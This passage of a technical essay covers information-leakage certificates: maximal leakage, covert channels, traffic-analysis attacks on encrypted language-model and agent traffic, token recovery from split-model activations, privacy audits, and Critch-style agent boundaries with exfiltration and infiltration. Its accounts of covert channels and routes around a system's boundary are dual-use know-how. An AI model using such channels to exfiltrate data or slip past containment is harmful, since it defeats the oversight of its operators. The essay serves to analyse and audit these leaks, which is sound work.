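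Maximal leakage is 1 bit here. Issa and colleagues show why by assigning a value to each correct answer. If identifying an ill patient is worth 100,000 times as much to the reader as identifying a healthy one, the report doubles the reader's average gain. Issa and colleagues prove that maximal leakage limits this increase for any non-negative values, so the owner doesn't need to know what the reader cares about. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) extends the approach to gains that depend on the probability of a correct guess, and to readers who can guess several times.

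Protecting every part of a secret may not protect the whole. Suppose the module tosses a coin and prints either its 256-digit binary secret or the secret with every digit flipped. The report reveals nothing about any single digit, and any guess at the secret will get half the digits wrong on average. But only two candidates remain, so the report has revealed 255 bits and the reader needs at most two guesses to find the secret.

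A certificate can also cover a different secret from the one the owner wants to protect. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani tested this with their text generator, which hides which of 128 subsets of a private collection is the real one. For each of two planted test records, they forced the 64 models whose subsets contained it to vote for the record's memorised continuation. They ran 2,000 trials per record in each setting, and each trial released one token.

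Without noise, the output revealed almost perfectly whether the record was in the secret subset. With a limit of 2⁻¹⁶ nats per token, membership made no detectable difference to the output. The system released the memorised token in 48.9% to 51.3% of trials when the record was in the subset, and in 50.6% to 51.2% when it wasn't. The noise was so strong that the system in effect chose at random between the memorised token and an alternative. An observer therefore learned almost nothing about membership, even though the memorised token appeared about half the time.

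The experiment used only GPT-2, a small model, and the memorisation was artificial, so it doesn't show how often a deployed system would print private text. In a separate test with ordinary training, even 4,096 repetitions of a planted record never made its continuation a model's top prediction. But the certificate allows the same gap without artificial memorisation. If every model had memorised the same random 256-bit password and the system printed it half the time, the output would carry 128 bits about the password and none about membership.

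## What does a certificate leave out, and how is it tested?

A limit on the module's report doesn't cover information that leaves by a route the owner has overlooked. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes this difficulty for shared computers. A customer wants to run someone else's program on confidential data and needs to be sure the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking access to files and messages isn't enough, because the program can also signal through things nobody designed as outputs.

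### Finding every route

The program's owner receives a copy of the bill, so the program can encode data in the amount. Lampson estimates that a strict format for bills would reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. The program can also open a file or leave it closed. A second program that tries to open the same file gets an error only if it is already open, and so learns one bit. Or the program can vary how heavily it uses the machine, while a second program measures the slowdown. That signal is noisy, but a suitable code gets the message through unless the slowdown is exactly zero.

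Lampson's strict solution lets the customer decide in advance everything the program could vary, including the bill. The operating system then enforces those choices, for instance by slowing the program down or adding needless disk accesses. Where the overhead is too high, he suggests limiting the capacity of the covert channels instead. Both solutions start from a list of channels, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could complete the list for even a moderately complex system. A certificate that adds up the capacities covers only the channels on the list.

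The US Department of Defense included such limits in its criteria for evaluating secure computers, first published in 1983. Developers who wanted one of the higher ratings had to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the maximum bandwidth of each, in bits per second. The criteria also suggested three thresholds, which the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) explains. The last column applies them to the module's secret.

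| Bandwidth of the channel | Advice in the criteria | Time to leak 256 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | Too high for a secure system, since many terminals ran at this speed | 2.6 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | Acceptable below this rate in most settings | 4.3 minutes |
| 0.1 bits per second | The system should be able to log the use of channels above this rate | 43 minutes |

According to the guide, no specific policy justifies the two lower thresholds, and the right limit depends on the secret. A 64-bit encryption key leaks in under 11 minutes at 0.1 bits per second, so the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second for a key that stays in use for eight hours. The module's clipped report carries at most 0.178 bits an hour, while a covert channel at 0.1 bits per second could carry 360, about 2,000 times as much.

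The guide tells developers to calculate the maximum bandwidth assuming no noise and no other running programs. Other programs can reduce a channel's bandwidth by up to about 75%, but only when they are active, whereas the module adds its noise to every report.

Some channels are easy to close once somebody notices them. For example, many systems numbered new processes consecutively. A sender could send a bit by either starting or not starting a process between two that the receiver started, and the receiver could read the bit from the gap between its two process numbers. This channel could carry 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems, and choosing the numbers at random could make its bandwidth negligible.

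### The size and timing of encrypted messages

Encryption hides a message's content but usually not its size or timing, which the module's gate keeps fixed. Language-model services often stream their answers in small pieces, so the sizes of the encrypted pieces reflect the lengths of the words. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes an attack in which an eavesdropper reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%. *Whisper Leak* (2025) presents classifiers that pick out conversations about a chosen sensitive topic from other traffic. For most language models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of these conversations they found with the share of their alarms that were correct.

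In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks on Cloud LLM Services*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sent 60 prompts of six kinds to ten models, 100 times each. From the size and timing of the encrypted replies alone, a classifier identified the kind of prompt 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. None of the test prompts were in its training data. By Fano's inequality, that success rate implies a flow of at least 0.9 bits per reply, out of the 2.58 bits needed to identify one of six kinds. The figure applies to this set of prompts and to models that the researchers ran themselves. The classifier also knew the six possible answers in advance, which a real eavesdropper might not.

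In a second experiment, teams of AI agents worked on ten kinds of task. A classifier that ignored message sizes still identified the kind of task 54% or 59% of the time, depending on how the agents coordinated, compared with 10% for guessing. Padding every message to the same length would therefore have left a large leak through their timing and order.

Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, prove that efficient systems must leak something in this way. Take two equally likely activities, such as watching a video and sending a chat message, and a statistic of their traffic, such as the number of bytes per minute. Four quantities then matter:

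- Δ is the difference between the two averages of the statistic before encryption and transmission.
- C is the average distortion that encryption and transmission add.
- L is the most that one unit of distortion can change the statistic.
- ρ is the share of the remaining difference that the observer's instruments preserve.

If 2LC is smaller than Δ, and the statistic is on a suitable scale, the flow is at least

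(1/(2 ln 2)) · [ρ(Δ − 2LC)/2]² bits.

With ρ = 0.8, Δ = 1 and LC = 0.2, the flow is at least 0.041 bits, and the best observer identifies the activity at least 62% of the time. But the leak is inevitable only if the system sends traffic roughly as it arrives, to save bandwidth and time. A gate that sends messages of one size on a fixed schedule distorts the traffic so much that 2LC is at least Δ, so the bound doesn't apply.

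### When a listed channel differs from the proof

A certificate that lists every channel still fails if the owner reuses the randomness that protects one of them. Politis and Pappas describe the closest example in research on split language models, a secret rotation that disguises the activations passing between a device and a server. An eavesdropper who has some activations and the text that produced them can work out much of the rotation and apply it to later messages. In tests on one large model, such an attacker recovered half of the tokens after about 260 to 620 known pairs, depending on where the network was split.

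The remedy is to change the rotation often, just as the module needs fresh noise every hour. But in one test on a smaller model, changing the rotation every 16 tokens cut the speed from 7.6 to 2.8 tokens per second.

Copies of a system can each meet their own limit while the total leakage grows. If 1,000 modules hold the same secret and each sends a clipped report with independent noise, the limit for all of them together is 178 bits an hour. The cumulative limit passes 256 bits when each module sends its second report. According to the National Computer Security Center's guide, the bandwidths of channels used in parallel add up, although the criteria neither required nor recommended counting the total. Ten channels of 0.1 bits per second could each stay below the level for logging and together carry one bit per second.

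The agent experiment by Pouryousef and colleagues shows the effect. When every agent could talk to every other, an observer who saw one agent's traffic identified the task 66.5% of the time. The figure rose to 84.3% when the observer saw the traffic of up to four agents. A limit for each agent would have to be low enough to keep the whole team within the owner's target.

Software can also differ from the mathematics it is meant to implement. Proofs about Laplace noise assume that the noise can be any real number, but a computer can store only finitely many. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that all four general-purpose differential privacy systems then publicly available were open to attack because of this difference.

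Suppose the module reports how many of its 256 digits are 1 and adds noise that is always a multiple of 0.3. If the true count is 128, the report might be 131.6, which is 128 plus twelve steps of 0.3. Neither 127 nor 129 can produce 131.6 in steps of 0.3, so an attacker who sees the report can rule out both neighbouring counts. The report has positive probability under one secret and zero under a neighbour, which violates ε-differential privacy for every finite ε. The gaps are far smaller in real software, but the last digits of the published number can still reveal them. Mironov proposed a way to produce the noisy answer with a proof that accounts for computer arithmetic.

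### What a successful attack proves

An attack gives a lower bound on information flow, so one that extracts more than the certified amount refutes the certificate. Suppose a tester claims to recover the module's secret from 30 days of clipped reports. At 0.178 bits each, the 720 reports carry at most 128.2 bits, and Fano's inequality limits the chance of recovering the whole secret to about 50.5%. One success is therefore weak evidence against the certificate. But if the tester succeeds in all 20 of 20 independent trials, each with a new secret, the chance of that result under a correct certificate is at most about one in a million. The owner then knows that something is wrong, but not whether the fault is in the noise, the clipping or an unlisted channel.

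Researchers call tests of this kind privacy audits when they apply them to differential privacy. The direct method runs the training program hundreds of times, with and without one chosen record, and estimates how often each version produces a given result. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, found a way to test many records at once:

1. The auditor chooses a set of test records, known as canaries, and tosses a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data.
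2. The network trains once.
3. The auditor scores each canary by how strongly the result suggests that it was included, then guesses "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest. Canaries in the middle need no guess.
4. The auditor compares the guesses with the coin tosses.

Under pure differential privacy, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). A single run produces all the guesses, so they might depend on one another. Steinke and colleagues prove that the test is still valid because, for any threshold, the number of correct guesses is no more likely to reach it than if each guess were independently right with that maximum probability. Approximate privacy adds a small term that depends on δ to this bound. The proof relies on the independence of the coin tosses that decide which canaries to include.

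The module's owner can run this audit on one report because the secret's 256 random digits can replace the coin tosses. If the report satisfies pure privacy with ε = 0.1 for each digit, a tester can expect to guess at most about 134 digits correctly. The probability of guessing 154 or more correctly is at most 5%, so a tester who does so can reject the claimed ε with 95% confidence.

If a programmer forgot to add the noise, the module would print its secret, and no finite ε would describe it. The tester would get all 256 digits right and easily refute the claim, but could conclude only that ε is at least 4.4, with 95% confidence. An audit with few guesses can therefore greatly underestimate a very large leak.

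Steinke and colleagues tested their method on a CIFAR-10 image classifier trained with DP-SGD. Their auditor could see the network's parameters throughout training. The proof showed that ε was at most 4, and the audit showed that it was at least 1.8. An ε of 1.8 limits the chance of a correct guess to 85.8%, compared with 98.2% for an ε of 4. Adding the canaries lowered the network's accuracy by less than 5%.

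The gap between 1.8 and 4 could mean that the proof is loose or that the attack is weak. Steinke and colleagues cite 2021 work by Milad Nasr and others, who found that the standard analysis of DP-SGD is tight for the attacker it assumes. This suggests that the attack and the limited data from one run account for much of the gap. The proof may still be loose against someone who sees only the finished network, because it also allows for attackers who see every training step.

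Pouryousef and colleagues' results contain a clearer sign of a weak attack. Their classifier averaged 65.1% accuracy when given both the encrypted request and the reply, but 67.4% with the reply alone. Extra data can't make the best possible attack less accurate, since the attack could ignore it. The classifier therefore didn't make full use of its data, and the owner can't tell from either score how well a better one would do.

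If the lower bound is above the upper bound, either the proof or the implementation must be wrong, unless the sample was unlucky. A weak attack can't explain the contradiction. Steinke and colleagues cite a 2022 audit by Florian Tramèr and colleagues of published code for private training. The attack succeeded more often than the claimed guarantee allowed, which showed that the code didn't satisfy it.

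### Passed tests mistaken for proof

A failed attack is much harder to interpret than a successful one. Politis and Pappas re-examined several studies of split language models from one research programme and sorted the claims into five groups:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | A working test found more leakage than the study allowed | 13 of 19 configurations in one study |
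| Non-detection | A working test stayed within the limit | An eavesdropper without the secret rotation |
| Undetermined | A necessary test was missing or unreliable | Privacy of the other 6 configurations |
| Invalid | The test measured something else | Activations compared with the wrong tokens |
| Out of scope | The claim covered a stronger attacker than the test did | A server that also receives gradients |

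In one study, the user's device mixed real data with decoys before sending it to the server. Tests on the activations it sent stayed within the study's limit on how much could be recovered about the tokens, and the developers took this as evidence that the whole exchange was private. But during training the device also returned gradients, which the server used to adjust its part of the network. The gradients for the decoys were exactly zero, so the server could separate real data from decoys in all 4,096 frames examined in each of nine runs. Tests that used both the gradients and the activations also recovered more about the tokens than the limit allowed.

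The first result was correct for an observer who sees only the activations, but it didn't apply to the server, which also sees the gradients. Limiting the size of each gradient and adding Gaussian noise hid which rows were decoys and slightly reduced accuracy. The researchers didn't test the noisy version against stronger attacks that reconstruct whole batches.

In another study, an indexing error paired each token's activation with the next token in the text, so the score measured how well an attacker could predict the next token instead of recovering the current one. The result therefore couldn't support the claim that the activations resisted reconstruction. The programme's near-zero MINE scores were a third case in which finding little leakage seemed to give an upper limit on it.

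The study of 19 configurations had the opposite problem. Its developers had reason to doubt their tests but still had sound evidence of leaks. The study required 24 probes, each a trained attack on a particular kind of information. Before testing a defence, a probe had to detect a leak in an unprotected control and find almost nothing in shuffled data. Only 4 of the 24 probes passed these checks, and they found breaches in 13 of the 19 configurations.

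The other 20 probes failed, so they could not show that any configuration was private. The 13 breaches still stand, because one working probe is enough to prove a leak. The remaining six configurations failed because they lost too much accuracy or because the remote part of the network contributed too little. Repairing the 20 probes could have revealed more breaches, but it could not have made any configuration pass.

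Politis and Pappas chose these studies after the results were known, so the totals don't show how often other researchers make the same mistakes. In a later pilot, the programme tested seven redesigned defences with rebuilt probes. One probe predicted the type of the next character from the activations, and a defence passed that test if the probe's accuracy was at most 2 percentage points above the baseline. All seven defences failed, with accuracy 9.7 to 11.2 points above the baseline.

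## Can these bounds certify the boundary of an agent?

Critch's exfiltration and infiltration exclude information that passes through a system's proper outputs and inputs, so some of the certificates that suit the module's owner do not bound either quantity.

### Which certificate limits which flow

A cap on the report, or noise in it, limits what the report line can carry but not exfiltration, the flow around that line. For example, a module that may print only one digit an hour could still send out information through a radio inside it.

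To limit exfiltration, the owner has to limit how much the socket and the room can depend on the interior once the state of the line is fixed. If the module's construction leaves no route out except the line, exfiltration is zero for every distribution of secrets. If there are leaks with independent noise, the sum of their capacities is a certified upper bound on exfiltration, provided the list of leaks is complete.

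| What the owner can prove | Limit on flow through the report (bits an hour) | Limit on exfiltration (bits an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| The report is one byte on a fixed schedule | 8 | none |
| The report is clipped, with a noise standard deviation of 2 | 0.178 | none |
| No route leads out except the report | none | 0 |
| Ten leaks exist, each with a capacity of 0.178 bits an hour, and no others | none | 1.78 |

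The value of a proof of isolation depends on where the boundary lies. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, a December 2025 post about finding agents in raw data, observes that the only exact boundary comes from the speed of light. Light travels slightly less than 30 cm in a nanosecond, so with time steps of a nanosecond, two 30 cm layers of air around the module make a perfect boundary, with the inner layer as A and the outer one as P. Nothing in the module can reach the outer layer or the room within one step. But with this boundary, the module's radio signals pass through A and count as proper output.

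Noise limits exfiltration only if it arises during the time step. Critch's observer knows the state of the whole room, including any jamming device in it, so a jammer that runs on a stored random sequence hides nothing. Noise stored in the module doesn't help either. That noise is part of V, so radiating it counts as exfiltration even if it is unrelated to the secret.

Critch's states are also meant to include every detail of the world. Heat noise is the motion of molecules, and an observer who knew every molecule's position and speed could predict and subtract much of it. A bound from heat noise therefore applies to a coarser description that treats molecular motion as chance. It doesn't bound Critch's exact quantity, since knowing more about the room can raise the flow. This hardly matters to the owner, because no reader knows where all the molecules are.

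The length of the time step matters too, although Critch doesn't consider it crucial. If a step lasts an hour, the module can choose a byte, put it on the line and have it read before the step ends. The byte then appears in the room's next state but not in the line's present state, so a proper report counts as eight bits of exfiltration.

A two-way wire causes a different problem. In the comments on *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, the AI researcher Scott Garrabrant objected that both sides, or neither, may seem to control a feature of the boundary. Suppose the module writes a random digit on a shared wire in even hours and the reader does so in odd hours. The reader's digits count as infiltration if the wire belongs to A, and the module's digits count as exfiltration if it belongs to P. Critch suggests assigning each feature by its Shapley value, a rule for dividing credit among contributors. That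 would settle whether the wire belongs to A or P, but some ordinary traffic would count as a leak either way.

### Which histories count?

Both of Critch's quantities are averages over a probability distribution of world histories, and his definition doesn't specify which distribution to use. If the distribution contains only one possible secret, exfiltration is zero even while the module broadcasts that secret, because there is no uncertainty to reduce. The AI researcher Abram Demski similarly points out in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) that any set of variables is a Markov blanket in a world where the value of every variable is already known.

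When a small pattern glides across an otherwise empty simulated world, so little happens that many ways of dividing the world into inside and outside have almost no infiltration. If the world also contains projectiles that the pattern dodges, some of those divisions have more infiltration. But someone has to decide which projectiles to include and how often they appear. One response is to base boundaries on the world's stable mechanisms and on interventions, which are deliberate changes to one part to see what happens to the rest.

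The program in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* has this problem. It groups variables from a simulation and tests whether each group has a blanket, allowing a small amount of leftover mutual information. If separate solar panels all respond to sunlight in the same way, the program identifies them as a single agent. Shading one panel would distinguish them, but the program uses only observational data.

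Observation alone can also suggest the wrong direction for a flow. Suppose someone in the room tosses a coin every hour, notes the result and sends it through the socket, and the module stores it. The module's memory and the notes share one bit per toss, but changing the memory by hand wouldn't change the notes. *Directed Information* (2026) shows that when two sequences can affect each other, the average divergence between observing the first and setting it exactly equals the information that flows from the second back to the first. Critch's formulas avoid this mistake because they fix the complete present state and cover only the next step, but they still depend on how likely each present state is.

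### Capacity as a limit over interventions

Channel capacity removes part of this difficulty because it is a maximum over all input distributions. *Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* (2011) points out that interventions define a channel, since each value to which someone sets the input gives a probability distribution of results. *Empowerment* (2013) introduces a measure of how much an agent could influence what it later senses, and defines it as the capacity of such a channel. For the module's interior, with the line, socket and room fixed at a, p and e, the corresponding capacity is

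C(a,p,e) = max I(V;(P′,E′) | a,p,e),

where the maximum runs over all distributions of V. In any time step, exfiltration is at most the largest value of C(a,p,e). This holds for every distribution of histories that the same mechanisms can produce, so the owner doesn't have to choose one.

Suppose the module's radio can send a 0, a 1 or nothing each hour. If the module never switches the radio on, exfiltration is zero, but the capacity is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits an hour. A small capacity would prove that no intervention on the interior could send more than that amount around the boundary. A large capacity shows only that information could leak. Capacity also doesn't determine where the boundary lies, since the two layers of air have a capacity of zero as well.

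The maximum is over every state the interior could be in, and some of those states would break the casing. For example, a module's battery could explode and scatter its memory chips. The owner therefore has to specify which interior states are possible. This is easier than giving their probabilities, and a designer can often enforce the restriction, as the clipping does for the report.

The channel also depends on the environment. Suppose the module leaks a radio signal of eight numbers with a norm of at most 1. Background noise with a standard deviation of 2 limits the leak to 0.178 bits an hour. If an eavesdropper's better receiver cuts the noise to 0.1, the limit rises to about 15 bits an hour.

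Averaging over environments can hide a leak completely, just as a secret key can. If a coin toss sets a switch in the room that determines whether a leaked bit arrives flipped, only an observer who knows the switch's position learns the bit. *Empowerment* states that, in general, capacity calculated without knowing the environment's state never exceeds the average capacity for an observer who knows it.

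An upper bound therefore has to cover the worst environment the owner allows. If that environment includes someone with a drill, the bound is probably useless; otherwise, the certificate depends on keeping such people away. This is ordinary security work for a module in a guarded building. But nobody can list the permitted environments for an animal in the open, and Critch's definition includes no rule for doing so.

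The owner also has to know how the channel behaves under intervention. *Empowerment* states that observed data are enough to determine this only if no common cause affects both input and output and the output doesn't affect the input. A complete description of the present state would rule out hidden common causes, but real descriptions are incomplete.

### Agents that move or change their matter

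Demski's main objection, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat, concerns agents that move. In a causal model whose variables describe small regions of space at particular times, a Markov blanket is a fixed set of those variables. If a grasshopper jumps left or right depending on what it sees, a blanket around both landing places also encloses empty air, and a blanket around neither no longer contains the grasshopper after it jumps. Finding out which way it went doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the probability model before anyone learns the variables' values. Demski concluded that the model would need a variable that represents the agent wherever it goes, but building such a model requires finding the agent first.

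John Wentworth, another AI researcher, replied that a blanket can be any quantity computed from the variables, not just a set of them. Skin temperature is an example, because it has a value wherever the skin is. Demski then added a note to his post saying that the argument had made an unnecessary assumption. Another commenter pointed out that Critch already defines the boundary as a function of the world's state, so the boundary can move.

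This reply preserves the definition but makes certificates harder to prove. Demski noted that such computed quantities may lack clear causal properties, which Critch needs to tell inputs from outputs. A capacity bound needs them too, because calculating one requires defining what it means to set the interior to a chosen state, and "skin temperature, wherever the skin is" doesn't specify which molecules to change. One suggestion in the discussion was to build a high-level causal model with a rule that translates each intervention on it into a consistent intervention on the detailed model.

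If the module travels on a robot, its casing shows which parts are inside, so the translation is easy. The owner still has to classify the movement correctly. If the robot turns left or right according to a digit of the secret, the command to its motor has to be part of A, or else the turn itself exfiltrates one bit.

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) tried to find moving boundaries in data with a program that labels each small element of a system as inside, boundary or environment. Labels can change over time, but never directly from inside to environment. Since every element has a blanket of some kind, the program searches for the labelling that gives the simplest account of the whole system. They trained it on 200 simulations of a burning fuse. It usually labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning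 zone as the boundary, although the fuel in the flame was constantly changing. In some runs it labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object instead.

These results answer the complaint that blankets can't describe flames, but they don't put an upper bound on any information flow. The program fits a linear model in which the inside and the environment have no direct link, so the flow around the boundary is zero in that model whatever the real system does. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that the program treats non-linear effects as noise and that nobody should rely on it for prediction.

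### A blanket for every division

Critch specifies the output first and then measures the information that gets past it. *Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) does the reverse. It starts with a system divided into two parts, X and Y, and defines X's output as the smallest summary of X's past that keeps everything useful for predicting Y's next step, given Y's own past. It defines Y's output in the same way. The two summaries together form the causal blanket.

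They prove that every division has exactly one causal blanket, apart from differences in labelling. If the module broadcasts its secret by radio, the secret simply becomes part of the output. The existence of a causal blanket is therefore no evidence of a good boundary. But the amount of information that the blanket carries can be large or small. If U is X's output, then

I(past of X; next Y | past of Y) = I(U; next Y | past of Y).

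An upper bound on this quantity covers both the report and the radio, so it is closer to what the owner of a secret needs than a bound on exfiltration is.

Rosas and colleagues also criticise the usual Markov blanket condition for comparing inside and outside at a single moment. Suppose a random bit passed between the module and its reader last year, and both still store it. The present boundary doesn't contain that bit, so the usual condition fails even though nothing has leaked. Critch's formulas handle this case correctly, because an observer who already knows the module's memory learns nothing more from the reader's.

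Even with a causal blanket, the next states of the two parts may still be related after both pasts are known, for instance because the measurements are too far apart in time to show one part affecting the other. If this remaining dependence is large, Rosas and colleagues consider the system poorly described in terms of perception and action. They also warn that if an observer sees only part of the system, the blanket describes which variables predict which, but doesn't guarantee what an intervention would do.

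### Cells and people

Nobody designed the channels of a cell or a person, so no plan lists them and no component enforces a limit on them. The bounds must come from physical facts about the body. Suppose two million nerve fibres run from a person's eyes to the brain, and each either fires or stays silent in every millisecond. The counting bound is then two billion bits a second, and dividing time more finely would give a larger bound.

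A bound based on the bandwidth of the eyes is too loose to restrict what anyone could learn by reading, and it limits the wrong flow for Critch's purpose. The eyes are part of P, and a virus or a blow to the head can harm a person without passing through them, so their bandwidth doesn't limit infiltration.

Natural noise can limit some of the information flow around a boundary. If outside electric fields shift the voltage inside a cell by at most a tenth of the standard deviation of its random fluctuations, and those fluctuations are Gaussian, one reading of the voltage carries at most 0.0072 bits about the field. A thousand readings a second with independent noise could carry about 7 bits per second.

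This calculation depends on the strength of the field and the behaviour of the noise, and it covers only one route. An engineer can build a module to meet such conditions, but a biologist can only measure whether a cell meets them. Samples can't rule out a rare strong field, so the result is a bound on a model of the cell, and it applies to the cell only if the model is right.

Certifying the boundary of a person is even harder. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* notes that its method fails without detailed data from inside the agent, which nobody can collect from a person. It also warns that overlooking a common cause can put the boundary in the wrong place.

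### What enters and what it does

Limiting infiltration doesn't limit the harm it can cause. Suppose one memory cell controls whether the module prints its secret, and an attacker can set that cell with a laser. A single bit of infiltration then releases 256 bits through the report.

Severe harm can also add almost no information. If the room contains a machine that has a one in 1,000 chance each hour of being ready to smash the module, the blow adds only about 0.011 bits an hour to infiltration. If the blow is certain to come, it adds nothing, because it resolves no uncertainty. Capacity is a better measure here because it compares a world with the blow to one without it, but that difference still counts as only one bit, the same as a harmless flicker of an indicator light.

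Much of what influences a person arrives through the senses and so doesn't count as infiltration. Someone can talk a victim into handing over their savings without any information going around the boundary. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) measures this kind of influence. It defines an agent's plasticity as the information that flows from the agent's observations to its later actions, and shows that plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, which is the environment's capacity to influence the agent.

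They also show that the flow from observations to actions and the flow from actions to observations add up to the mutual information between the two sequences. So if the module receives one byte and sends one byte every hour, the two flows total at most 192 bits a day. Blocking all the inputs would reduce the module's plasticity to zero. That may be right for a module, but Abel and colleagues suggest that a system without plasticity isn't an agent.

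Information can cross a boundary with the system's agreement. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their boundaries to exchange DNA. If Bailey's own decision rule leads it to open up, Critch doesn't regard the exchange as a violation.

Counting bits cannot distinguish this from a forced exchange. The same DNA could enter through a membrane that Bailey opened or one that Alex pierced. If each sequence has the same probability in both cases, the mutual information is the same. The capacity is also the same if the same sequences could get through.

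To tell the two cases apart, an observer would have to know Bailey's decision rule and whether that rule caused the membrane to open. Even this can be misleading, because if an attacker changes the memory cell that controls the module's lock, the module will still open by following its own rule. A certificate that no information had entered around the boundary beforehand would rule out this attack, but one that allowed a single bit might not. A stolen password would open the same lock without any infiltration.
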